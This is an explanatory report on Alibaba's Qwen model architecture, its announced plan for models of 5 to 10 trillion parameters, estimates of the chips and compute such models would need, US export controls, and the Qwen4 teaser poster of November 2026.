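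A rough selection could miss something important, so Qwen trained the indexer to imitate full attention. For 1,000 steps, Qwen trained only the indexer, using the share of attention that the existing layers gave to each part of the text. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 200 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 76.8 on eight general benchmarks, compared with 75.9 for the full-attention version. In MRCR, a test of finding passages hidden in long texts, it did slightly worse at 128,000 tokens (96.0 against 97.1) but better at a million (26.4 against 20.7). Both scores at a million tokens are poor, so a model that accepts a text that long can't necessarily find what is in it.

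### Four parallel streams between layers

In an ordinary model, each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it received and passes on the sum. This is called a residual connection. All layers share the same list, so later additions can obscure what an early layer contributed.

Qwen's Gated Residual carries four lists of numbers for each token instead of one. Before each attention or expert step, the model multiplies each number in the lists by its own gate, a value between 0 and 1, and averages the lists into a single input. It then adds the step's result to each list in a different proportion. The model recalculates the gates and proportions for every token.

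One list can therefore preserve early information while the others change. Qiu and colleagues found this division in all five trained models they examined. In one 20-layer model, the first layer's attention step supplied 13.8% of the input to the attention step 15 layers later, compared with 2.0% in an otherwise identical model with a single list. In a separate comparison of models with 25 billion parameters, the Gated Residual raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 50.9 to 54.7.

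Unlike sparse attention, the Gated Residual makes the model slower than the plain version, because the accelerator has to move four lists in and out of memory. It is faster only than earlier designs with several lists. Those designs usually include a step that mixes the lists with one another. Qwen found that this step added little and left it out, which saves one reading of all four lists in every block. Storing the lists at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the remaining memory traffic. The overhead is still noticeable. LMSYS reports that the entire model ran 7.6% faster in one test after the SGLang developers rewrote the code that combines the lists.

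Qwen also tried reading only the two lists with the highest gates. This made almost no difference during pre-training, but the model became clearly worse after post-training, so Qwen dropped the idea. Developers can't easily repeat a very large model's full training run to catch such a mistake, so they have good reason to try a new architecture on a small model first.

For large models, the more valuable saving may be in training. Qiu and colleagues deliberately provoked instability by making each parameter update three times the optimal size. An ordinary model then had 32 sudden jumps in the loss per 10,000 steps, and adding a gate of the same kind reduced this to about three. The full training run of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had none. Such jumps can force developers to restart from a saved copy, which wastes more computation for larger models.

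### Similar scores for a ninth of the training compute

Qiu and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with Qwen3.7-Plus, both before post-training. Qwen3.7-Plus has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored higher on eight of fourteen benchmarks and at most 2.6 points lower on the other six. It has about a third as many active parameters and was trained on about a third as many tokens. Training compute is usually estimated as proportional to the product of the two, so it took roughly a ninth as much.

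The architecture accounts for only part of the improvement, because Qwen had also changed both the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and the size of the steps it takes. A fairer comparison uses the same data and algorithm for each model over the first 276 billion tokens of training. The Gated Residual lowered the loss by 0.026 compared with the Qwen3.5 design, and the N-gram table and some refinements lowered it by another 0.032. The total reduction of 0.058 is substantial, at more than twice the 0.021 to 0.027 that separated a plain model from the various four-list designs in Qwen's smaller tests.

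The finished model's coding scores are weaker evidence about the architecture. It scored 58.7 on the programming tasks of DeepSWE 1.1, compared with 16.5 for Qwen3.7-Plus, according to the model card that Unsloth reproduces. But Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model without any of the new components, scored 42.2, so much of the gain probably came from better post-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the new model was only 1.4 points ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus.

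## What Alibaba announced on 22 September 2026

Alibaba presented its plan for larger models on the opening day of the Apsara Conference, its annual cloud event in Hangzhou, less than four weeks after publishing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Eddie Wu gave the opening speech, Dayiheng Liu followed with a talk about the Qwen language models, and the company issued a written statement the same day. Accounts of all three include the range of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, but the accounts differ on which models it covers and how firm it is.

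### Wu's speech and the written statement

Wu said that the Qwen team planned to train a new model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026). In the published accounts of the speech, Wu doesn't link the figure to Qwen4.5, Qwen5 or any other version.

The English reports may mention a single model only because of how the Chinese was translated. 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026) uses 新模型, which can mean "a new model" or "new models", since Chinese nouns normally have no plural form. IT之家's report from the conference, *阿里吴泳铭：全力投入 AI 基础设施建设* (2026), does specify one model, but in 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), Wu speaks of future models in general. The speech is therefore compatible with the written statement, which mentions two generations.

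Alibaba's English statement, distributed through Media OutReach Newswire as *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), described the Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 series as "projected to scale up to 5 to 10 trillion parameters". This is an expectation and doesn't commit Alibaba to either number. The range presumably applies only to the largest models in each series, since a Qwen generation normally includes small models as well as a flagship (the Qwen3.8 models start at 27 billion parameters).

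The Chinese reports are firmer. IT之家's *阿里 Qwen4 和下代视频模型训练中，Qwen4.5 后模型将扩展至 5-10T 参数* (2026) states that Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 "will" grow to this size, while 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, calls it a plan. Several of these reports share passages almost word for word, so they probably draw on a Chinese text from Alibaba. The fullest of them, IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展* (2026), specifies that the figure is for total parameters, and that the total will reach 5 trillion "or even" 10 trillion. This wording suggests that 5 trillion is the nearer goal and 10 trillion the more ambitious one, a distinction missing from the English statement.

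### Liu's roadmap and the four Qwen4 versions

The talk was Liu's first public appearance as head of Qwen, which had been without a permanent leader since Lin left in March. 字母榜 reports that Liu joined Alibaba in 2021 and had led pre-training, post-training and coding since Lin left.

According to 雷峰网's *云栖大会观察*, Liu showed a roadmap in which the Qwen4 series would arrive soon, followed by Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, which would move towards 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Yotta Labs' *Qwen 4* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells access to AI models, quotes Liu as saying Qwen4 would come "very soon". The exact words appear only in that post, but they fit the roadmap.

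The evidence that Alibaba also named the versions of Qwen4 that day is much weaker. Further down in the same post, Yotta Labs writes that the company announced four at the conference:

- Max, the flagship
- Plus, a balanced model that also handles images
- Flash, for fast, high-volume work
- a 27-billion-parameter model with open weights

But Yotta Labs writes in its entry for 22 September that Alibaba gave no tiers or specifications. Neither the English statement's passage on Qwen4 nor 雷峰网's account of the roadmap includes the list. The list also closely matches the models Alibaba already had, so someone could easily have guessed it. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), Alibaba promised smaller open-weight models when it released Qwen4-Max in November, but didn't give their names or sizes. Max is the only one of the four that Alibaba has clearly confirmed.

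### Alibaba's reasons for building larger models

Wu said the larger models are meant to complete "more complex, longer-horizon tasks" and bring Alibaba closer to artificial superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human abilities. At the previous year's conference, he had already described human-level AI as only a starting point on the way to a superintelligence that improves itself, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026).

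Most of Wu's speech was about the quantity of machine thinking. He estimated that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as humans and predicted that they would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much as humans, an increase of more than 33,000-fold. He did not explain how to measure thinking, so the numbers are best read as a claim that demand will be enormous. Such demand would justify building more chips and data centres, and Alibaba announced a new chip, the Zhenwu V900, and a target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. But it is a poor argument for larger models, because if the goal were simply to maximise machine thinking, a smaller model that needs less computation per token would produce more of it on the same hardware.

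Liu argued more directly for size, saying that the upper limit on a basic model's intelligence still depends on continued investment in computing power, data and model size. He said Alibaba would keep increasing the computation it uses for pre-training. IT168 similarly reports that larger parameter counts still improve performance. Neither account includes a measurement that separates the effect of size from that of data or training methods.

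雷峰网 illustrates Qwen's growth by comparing Qwen3.8-Max with the flagship of two years earlier, which had 72 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-Max has 33 times as many, but computation per token rose by only about a third. The older model was dense, so it used all 72 billion parameters for every token, while Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion.

Alibaba is relying on the new architecture to limit the cost of larger models. 雷峰网 cites Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which cost far less to train than its predecessor and is priced at a quarter as much per million input tokens. But the training saving came mostly from using fewer active parameters and training tokens, so most of it would be lost on a 5-trillion-parameter flagship if Alibaba raised both, as Liu's call for more pre-training computation implies.

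Wu also described recursive self-improvement, in which models help develop better models, as a route to superintelligence that doesn't depend on size. Alibaba reported that Qwen3.8-Max had run 33 automated improvement cycles over more than a month, and that these and other changes to its training had raised its Intelligence Index score from 40 to 45. Liu was fairly cautious, saying this work had only begun to play a part in developing models and chips.

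Wang Chao, founder of the Chinese think tank Wenyuan, told 北京商报 that investing in models, chips and computing centres at the same time required extremely strong coordination, technology and commercial skill from Alibaba, and that the outcome was quite uncertain.

### What Alibaba left open

Alibaba gave no release date for Qwen4.5 or Qwen5. It said only that the Qwen4 series would arrive soon, and Qwen4-Max followed 55 days later.

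It is also unclear which generation would reach which size. Qwen4.5 could have about 5 trillion parameters and Qwen5 about 10 trillion, which would fit the phrase "5 trillion or even 10 trillion". Or the range may reflect that Alibaba hasn't settled on a size for either. Reaching 5 trillion parameters would take roughly the same increase as the one from Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba made in less than a year. Reaching 10 trillion would then require another doubling.

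The plan also gives no figures for active parameters or training data, which outsiders would need to estimate what the models will cost to train and run.

Alibaba did not explain whether the total of 5 to 10 trillion parameters includes the N-gram embedding tables. According to Yotta Labs, Qwen4-Max has a table of 328 billion parameters in addition to its backbone of 2.4 trillion. At that ratio, a backbone of 5 trillion parameters would come with a table of about 0.7 trillion, and a backbone of 10 trillion with a table of about 1.4 trillion. At the ratio of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the tables would have about 2 trillion and 4.1 trillion parameters.

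IT168's reference to total parameters doesn't settle this. TecAdmin also gives 2.4 trillion as the total for Qwen4-Max, but IT之家's *2.4 万亿参数阿里通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* makes clear that this number covers only the backbone.

Alibaba did not promise to publish the weights of the larger models. It released the weights of one recent flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but kept those of another, Qwen4-Max, private.

### How the range became "10 trillion"

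Reuters included both numbers in its first headline, published shortly after 1 p.m. Hangzhou time. By that evening, Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) described the model in its opening as "up to four times larger" than the flagship, though the summary under the headline gave the full range. The article also described Alibaba as already developing the model, although Wu had said Alibaba planned to train it.

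Other outlets emphasized the upper figure. The Russian headline *Alibaba замахнулась на ИИ-модель до 10 трлн параметров* (2026) mentions only a model of up to 10 trillion parameters, but the article gives the range. In Hong Kong, am730's *雲棲大會杭州開幕 阿里國產晶片真武V900 料明年首季量產* (2026) omits the lower figure altogether, reporting that the Qwen team planned to train a model of up to 10 trillion parameters.

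Alibaba shared responsibility for this with journalists. Its English statement put "future model's scale to 10 trillion parameters" in a subheading, above the paragraph with the full range, and editors could have taken the number from there. Readers who remember only "10 trillion" may see a Qwen5 with 5 trillion parameters as a failure, even though it would meet the projection.

Alibaba's shares rose 5.1% in Hong Kong that day. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the larger models, because the company announced the new chip and the data-centre target at the same time.

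### How the plan resurfaced in November

On 28 October, the Philippine news site Philstar republished the September statement as *Alibaba unveils roadmap on full-stack AI strategy* (2026), without the original date. The text described Qwen4 as currently in training and referred only to "this year's" conference, so readers could easily mistake the five-week-old plan for news. The Qwen4 teaser followed nine days later, and some November reports treated the two as a single announcement.

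The timing made it easy for anyone who read the plan beside the teaser to conclude, mistakenly, that Qwen4 itself would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Alibaba had published no size for Qwen4, so the range for the later models was the most prominent number available. When the preview of Qwen4-Max opened on 11 November, 凤凰网 noted that the company had still not disclosed the model's parameter count, its training data or whether it would release the weights. Yotta Labs did distinguish the plan from the teaser in its post, dating them separately and pointing out that the teaser named neither a model nor a date.

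Alibaba does not seem to have repeated the plan when it released Qwen4-Max on 16 November. IT之家, which drew on the Qwen team's blog post, mentions upcoming smaller Qwen4 models but not Qwen4.5 or Qwen5.

Three days later, Wu told financial analysts on a call that Alibaba was already training the next generation of Qwen models on chips from T-Head, its chip unit, according to 第一财经's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026). Qwen4-Max was already on sale, so the next generation could well be Qwen4.5. But the article, a short summary of the call, doesn't name the new model or give its size, so it doesn't show that Alibaba had begun training one with 5 trillion parameters or more.

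## What a model of 5 to 10 trillion parameters would need

Alibaba has published only a range for the total parameters of Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, so any estimate of their training compute rests on assumptions. Under plausible assumptions, Alibaba already has hardware that could run a 10-trillion-parameter model, and about 20,000 of its current chips could train a 5-trillion-parameter model in roughly four months. Setting aside that many chips is harder, because customers want more computing power than the company can supply.

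### Memory for the weights

T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, unveiled its current accelerator, the Zhenwu M890, in May 2026. It has 144 gigabytes of memory, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. Its successor, the Zhenwu V900, has 216 gigabytes. Dividing the size of the model's weights by the memory of one chip gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold the weights.

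| Total parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory | M890 chips | V900 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion | 16 | 4.8 TB | 34 | 23 |
| 2.4 trillion | 8 | 2.4 TB | 17 | 12 |
| 2.4 trillion | 4 | 1.2 TB | 9 | 6 |
| 5 trillion | 16 | 10 TB | 70 | 47 |
| 5 trillion | 8 | 5 TB | 35 | 24 |
| 5 trillion | 4 | 2.5 TB | 18 | 12 |
| 10 trillion | 16 | 20 TB | 139 | 93 |
| 10 trillion | 8 | 10 TB | 70 | 47 |
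| 10 trillion | 4 | 5 TB | 35 | 24 |

A real system needs more chips than this to leave room for users' texts. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them holds about 2.3 terabytes. Qwen3.8-Max at 8 bits is slightly too large for one such server, which is consistent with vLLM's advice to use two. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need at least five at the same precision.

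Since August, Alibaba Cloud has rented out groups of 64 linked M890s, designed to run mixture-of-experts models with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026). Such a group has 9.2 terabytes of memory. At 8 bits, 10 trillion parameters take up 10 terabytes, so a model of that size fits only if the operator stores at least about a sixth of the weights at 4 bits, and more than that to leave room for users' texts. With all the weights at 4 bits, about 4.2 terabytes would remain. If the model stored as much attention data per token as Qwen3.8-Max, that would be enough for about 45 texts of a million tokens each. (An N-gram table would add to the total, but the servers' ordinary memory could hold it.)

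A model that fits in memory could still be expensive to run. If active parameters grew in proportion to the total, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about four times as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3.8-Max, so the same chips could serve only about a quarter as many users.

### Training compute

Suppose that a model with 5 trillion parameters has the same ratio of active to total parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, which is 95 billion to 2.4 trillion, or just under 4%. It would then have about 198 billion active parameters. Suppose also that Alibaba trains it on 36 trillion tokens, the number it used for Qwen3-Max. At six operations per active parameter and token, the training compute is:

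**6 × 198 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

Using Qwen4-Max's lower ratio, with about 3% of its backbone's parameters active, reduces the result by a quarter. Doubling the training text doubles the result.

| Active share | Training tokens | 5 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, as in Qwen3.8-Max | 36 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3%, as in Qwen4-Max | 36 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
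| 4%, as in Qwen3.8-Max | 72 trillion | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 3%, as in Qwen4-Max | 72 trillion | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, and the number of parameters accounts for only a factor of two of that difference. The assumed ratios are reasonable, since Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next all have between 3.7% and 4.8% of their parameters active. But Alibaba could instead keep 95 billion parameters active and only add experts, in which case training on 36 trillion tokens would take about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP whatever the total size.

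The number of training tokens is harder to guess. Liu called for more data as well as larger models, which suggests more than 36 trillion. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next nearly matched an older, larger model after training on about a third as many tokens.

### From operations to chips

An M890 can perform 0.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Peddie (2026), in *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative*. No chip sustains its theoretical maximum in training, because it spends part of the time waiting for data. Alibaba has not published the share it achieves, so 35% is an assumption here. A day has 86,400 seconds, and the lower-token case for 5 trillion parameters at Qwen3.8-Max's ratio comes to:

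**4.3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (0.6 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 86,400) ≈ 2.4 million accelerator-days**

At 20% utilisation it would be about 4.1 million.

For comparison, Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which is slightly larger than Qwen3.8-Max, on 20,000 Nvidia chips rented from Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denies that they were H200s but does not deny the deal. The White House says Moonshot also had access to more advanced Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, so it may have used more than the 20,000.

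The table shows how long 20,000 chips of various kinds would need, with 36 trillion tokens, Qwen3.8-Max's ratio and 35% utilisation throughout.

| Chip | Assumed operations per second | 5 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E | 0.2 × 10¹⁵ | 353 days | 707 days |
| Zhenwu M890 | 0.6 × 10¹⁵ | 118 days | 236 days |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 71 days | 141 days |
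| Zhenwu V900 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 39 days | 79 days |

The figures for the 810E and the V900 are guesses based on T-Head's statements that each new chip has three times the performance of the one before. T-Head may have compared the chips at different precisions. If it compared the V900's speed at 8 bits with the M890's at 16, the V900 would perform only about 0.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, and the training run would take twice as long as the table shows.

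All the times cover a single successful pre-training run. They leave out post-training, failed runs and the many smaller experiments a lab does first.

Memory is a smaller obstacle in training than time. A common setup needs 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A 5-trillion-parameter model would therefore need 80 terabytes, which 556 M890s could hold. But at 35% utilisation, those chips would need more than 11 years to finish the training run.

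### Why communication between chips becomes a bottleneck

A model with trillions of parameters doesn't fit on one chip, so operators spread its experts over many. If 64 chips run Qwen3.8-Max, each chip might hold 8 of the 512 experts in every layer. In each layer, the router picks ten experts for a token, and these may be on ten different chips. The chip handling the token has to send its list of 8,192 numbers to those chips, wait for the ten results, and combine them before the next layer can start.

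At 16 bits per number, the list is about 16 kilobytes. Sending it to ten chips and getting ten lists back moves about 330 kilobytes per layer, or about 30 megabytes per token over 92 layers. The M890's links to its neighbours carry 800 gigabytes per second, so the transfer takes about 0.04 milliseconds. An M890 running at its theoretical maximum speed needs about 0.32 milliseconds for the token's arithmetic.

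The transfer is much slower over an ordinary data-centre network. *Alibaba unveils roadmap on full-stack AI strategy* describes a new network with ports of 800 gigabits per second, or 100 gigabytes per second. If each chip has one such port, the transfer takes about 0.3 milliseconds, almost as long as the arithmetic. Engineers can reduce the delay by sending 8-bit numbers or by computing one batch of tokens while another is in transit, but they can't eliminate it. The delay grows when many tokens need the same expert, because the other chips then wait for the one that holds it.

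A supernode is meant to keep this traffic off the slower network. It links many accelerators through dedicated switches, so any two can exchange data at high speed. According to Yicai Global, T-Head's switch connects 64 M890s at full bandwidth, and a 128-chip version of the supernode cuts the delay for each message to hundreds of nanoseconds. Short delays matter because Qwen3.8-Max needs two exchanges in each of its 92 layers, or 184 for every token it generates.

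Supernodes can also compensate for weaker chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips, each with about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. The system has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system and 3.6 times the memory. Using more but weaker chips suits a mixture of experts, which needs a lot of memory for the amount of arithmetic it does, as long as the operator can get enough chips and electricity.

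The size of a supernode therefore limits how large a model can be and still run well. At 8 bits, a model with 10 trillion parameters doesn't fit in the memory of 64 M890s but does fit in that of 128. At 16 bits it fits in neither, and part of the traffic between experts would have to use the slower network. Training needs several times more memory, so even a model with 5 trillion parameters would need several M890 supernodes.

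### The V900 and its 500,000-chip clusters

The V900 would ease this limit. More than 1,000 of the chips can work as a single system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026). Such a system would have at least 216 terabytes of fast memory, more than the 160 terabytes needed to train a model with 10 trillion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter. Each chip's links carry 1,200 gigabytes per second, 50 percent more than the M890's. The V900 also calculates directly with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Alibaba plans to begin mass production and sales in the first quarter of 2027, two quarters earlier than it had planned in May.

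Wu called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, but Alibaba has not published the chip's operations per second, power use or memory speed. TechRadar's *Alibaba wants to expand data center capacity past 20 GW by 2032* compares it with Huawei's Ascend 960DT, due in the same quarter, which has more memory (288 gigabytes) and faster links (2,200 gigabytes per second). Huawei says the 960DT performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits. The V900 might well be faster at arithmetic but worse at running a very large mixture-of-experts model, which depends heavily on memory and links.

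Alibaba also says that a single cluster can have up to 500,000 V900s. TechRadar points out that this may be a theoretical limit rather than a system anyone has built. By May, T-Head had shipped just over 560,000 Zhenwu chips across all generations. The plan for Qwen requires a far smaller cluster. At the speed assumed above, 20,000 V900s could train a 10-trillion-parameter model in less than three months.

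### Which chips trained Qwen

Running a model on Alibaba's chips is much easier than training one on them. An operator can run separate copies of a model on many supernodes, so a fault in one affects only some users. Training has to keep thousands of chips synchronized for months. There is good evidence that the chips can run large models. According to The Business Times, Wu said in September that the M890 supernode already handled models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Global Times' *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (2026) names Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 as examples.

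The evidence about training is much thinner, and the older reports point to Nvidia. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba was training its latest models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia's chips. The report relied on two people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Alibaba leased the capacity from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*.

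T-Head launched the Zhenwu 810E in January 2026. Alibaba Cloud had deployed the chip in clusters of 10,000 and thoroughly optimised it for training and running Qwen, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026). This does not show that the chip had trained a flagship model. Geopolitechs' *Zhenwu AI chip and Alibaba's three-pillar AI stack* found little public information about its use in training, but said future versions of Qwen might rely on it. At the assumed speed, 10,000 of these chips would have needed almost two years to train a model with 5 trillion parameters.

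Wu's statement on 19 November that T-Head's chips were already training the next generation is the strongest evidence so far. He also expected them to fully support ultra-large-scale training by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). This implies that they didn't yet do so in November. Some of the training may still run on Nvidia hardware, or T-Head's chips may be training only the smaller models. Alibaba has not disclosed which chips trained Qwen3.8-Max or Qwen4-Max.

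### US export controls and China's own import limits

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It never approved sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there but allowed the older H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed H200 applications case by case, and it has approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

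Few of the chips reached the mainland, largely because the Chinese government wants technology companies to use domestic processors and restricts imports of the H200. Financial Express reports that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The 5-trillion-parameter run would take about 141 days on 10,000 H200s used for nothing else. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China.

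Renting chips abroad was the main alternative. Earlier rules restricted the sale of chips to Chinese companies but left them free to use the same chips remotely in other countries' data centres, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November to close this gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, with an exception for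 US companies.

The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it calculates with. This equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 35% utilisation, 750 H200s would take more than five years to train the hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters. Alibaba couldn't avoid the limit by splitting the run across several sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. The company could still rent small amounts for experiments.

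Analysts disagree about how much the rule will hurt Alibaba. In The Business Times' *Alibaba's AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*, one market strategist called it an important setback. JPMorgan Chase's analysts expected little direct effect on revenue because they estimated that Alibaba earns less than 10% of its cloud revenue from AI services abroad. But revenue is a poor guide to the effect on training. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba has not said that Qwen will take longer to train, but Tencent has admitted this of its own next model, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*.

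### Supply, demand and the 20-gigawatt target

With Nvidia's chips harder to get, Alibaba depends increasingly on how many chips T-Head can get manufactured. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of AI chip shipments in China was 34%, down sharply from a year earlier, and Huawei's was 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Baptista and Pan (2026), *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. T-Head accounted for 7% of the roughly 2 million chips shipped, or about 140,000. Global Times notes that Bernstein Research had predicted a much faster shift, with Nvidia falling to around 8% for the whole year and Huawei rising to about 50%. IDC's figures are the better guide because they cover actual shipments, although IDC did not specify whether they include smuggled chips.

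Twenty thousand M890s would be about a seventh of what T-Head shipped in those six months. That share is large but manageable for a company that prioritizes a bigger model. But T-Head has more than 650 customers, and Alibaba needs its chips to run existing models as well as to train new ones. Wu acknowledged in September that medium- to long-term demand "far outpaces our supply capabilities".

It is unclear who makes the chips. US export controls largely prevent Chinese companies from using the Taiwanese market leader TSMC, and China's own SMIC has limited capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils powerful AI chip to drive global data centre expansion*. The November rule also makes it harder for foreign manufacturers to accept orders from chip designers without US approval. Even if the V900 is well designed, T-Head may not be able to get large numbers of the chips in 2027.

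In September, Alibaba set a target of operating more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. China as a whole had about 20 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Microsoft operates about 12, according to The Daily Upside's *Can Alibaba Become a Serious Hyperscaler?*. Most of Alibaba's planned capacity would serve customers, and training any single model would need only a small part of it. Even 500,000 chips using 700 watts each, the maximum for an H200, would draw 0.35 gigawatts, or less than 2% of the planned capacity, though cooling and other equipment would add to this.

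Less than two months later, on the same call where he discussed T-Head's role in training, Wu said that Alibaba might lower the target and cut its capital spending. He cited changes in computing policy around the world, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Alibaba would also invest more actively in domestic chips and their supply chain. HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會* (2026) reports that Wu expected 2027 and 2028 to be perhaps the two tightest years for computing power in China. Alibaba would most likely be training Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 in those years if it keeps to roughly its recent pace.

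### Does scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

During a panel discussion at a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin, then still Qwen's technical lead, estimated that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). This was a rough guess, and the upper end looks high. But Lin knew firsthand how Qwen used its own share. He said that delivering services to customers took up the vast majority of the team's computing power, whereas OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research for the next generation.

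The deal with Moonshot is an example of this conflict. Alibaba rented Moonshot 20,000 chips, enough to train a very large Qwen model, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 then scored slightly higher than Qwen3.8-Max on the Intelligence Index. The deal may still have been good business, since Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot.

Lin also argued that having few chips can be an advantage because it forces a lab to develop its algorithms and computing systems together, while rich labs sometimes waste chips on useless training runs. He suggested going further and designing the next model and the next chip as a pair. Alibaba is unusually well placed to do this because it owns both Qwen and T-Head.

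Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's large saving in training compute gives this argument some support. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told the same conference that a different training algorithm had let his company get twice as much out of each token. A saving of that size would cut training time on 20,000 M890s from 118 days to 59.

But greater efficiency closes the gap with American labs only if those labs don't make the same gains. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, so a lab with ten times as many chips can use them too. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, warned at the conference that the gap might even be widening, because the best American models are mostly closed and hard to compare. Efficient training also doesn't shrink the finished model. Alibaba will still need 5 terabytes of fast memory for every copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model it runs at 4 bits.

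## The Qwen4 teaser of 6 November 2026

On Friday 6 November, about six weeks after the Apsara Conference, the official Qwen account on X shared a poster of birds over a dark sea. Yotta Labs describes the flock as fish-shaped. The poster has an unfinished Chinese sentence, 北冥有鱼,其名为 _, which means "In the northern darkness there is a fish, and its name is ...". Below it is an English line, "The becoming begins."

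The poster does not identify a model or give a version number, release date or parameter count. People took it for a Qwen4 teaser because it came from the Qwen team, Alibaba had announced in September that Qwen4 was in training, and Liu had promised it "very soon". This inference was sensible, and it proved right within days.

### The fish that turns into a bird

The missing word is Kun. The sentence opens the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Daoist philosophy whose oldest chapters date from around the fourth century BC, and most Chinese readers can complete it easily. Kun is a fish so large that nobody knows how many thousand li it measures (a li is now half a kilometre). It changes into a bird called Peng, whose wings in flight are like clouds hanging from the sky, and sets off for the southern ocean. "The becoming begins" fits the moment when Kun becomes Peng, and a flock of birds in the shape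 of a fish shows both animals at once.

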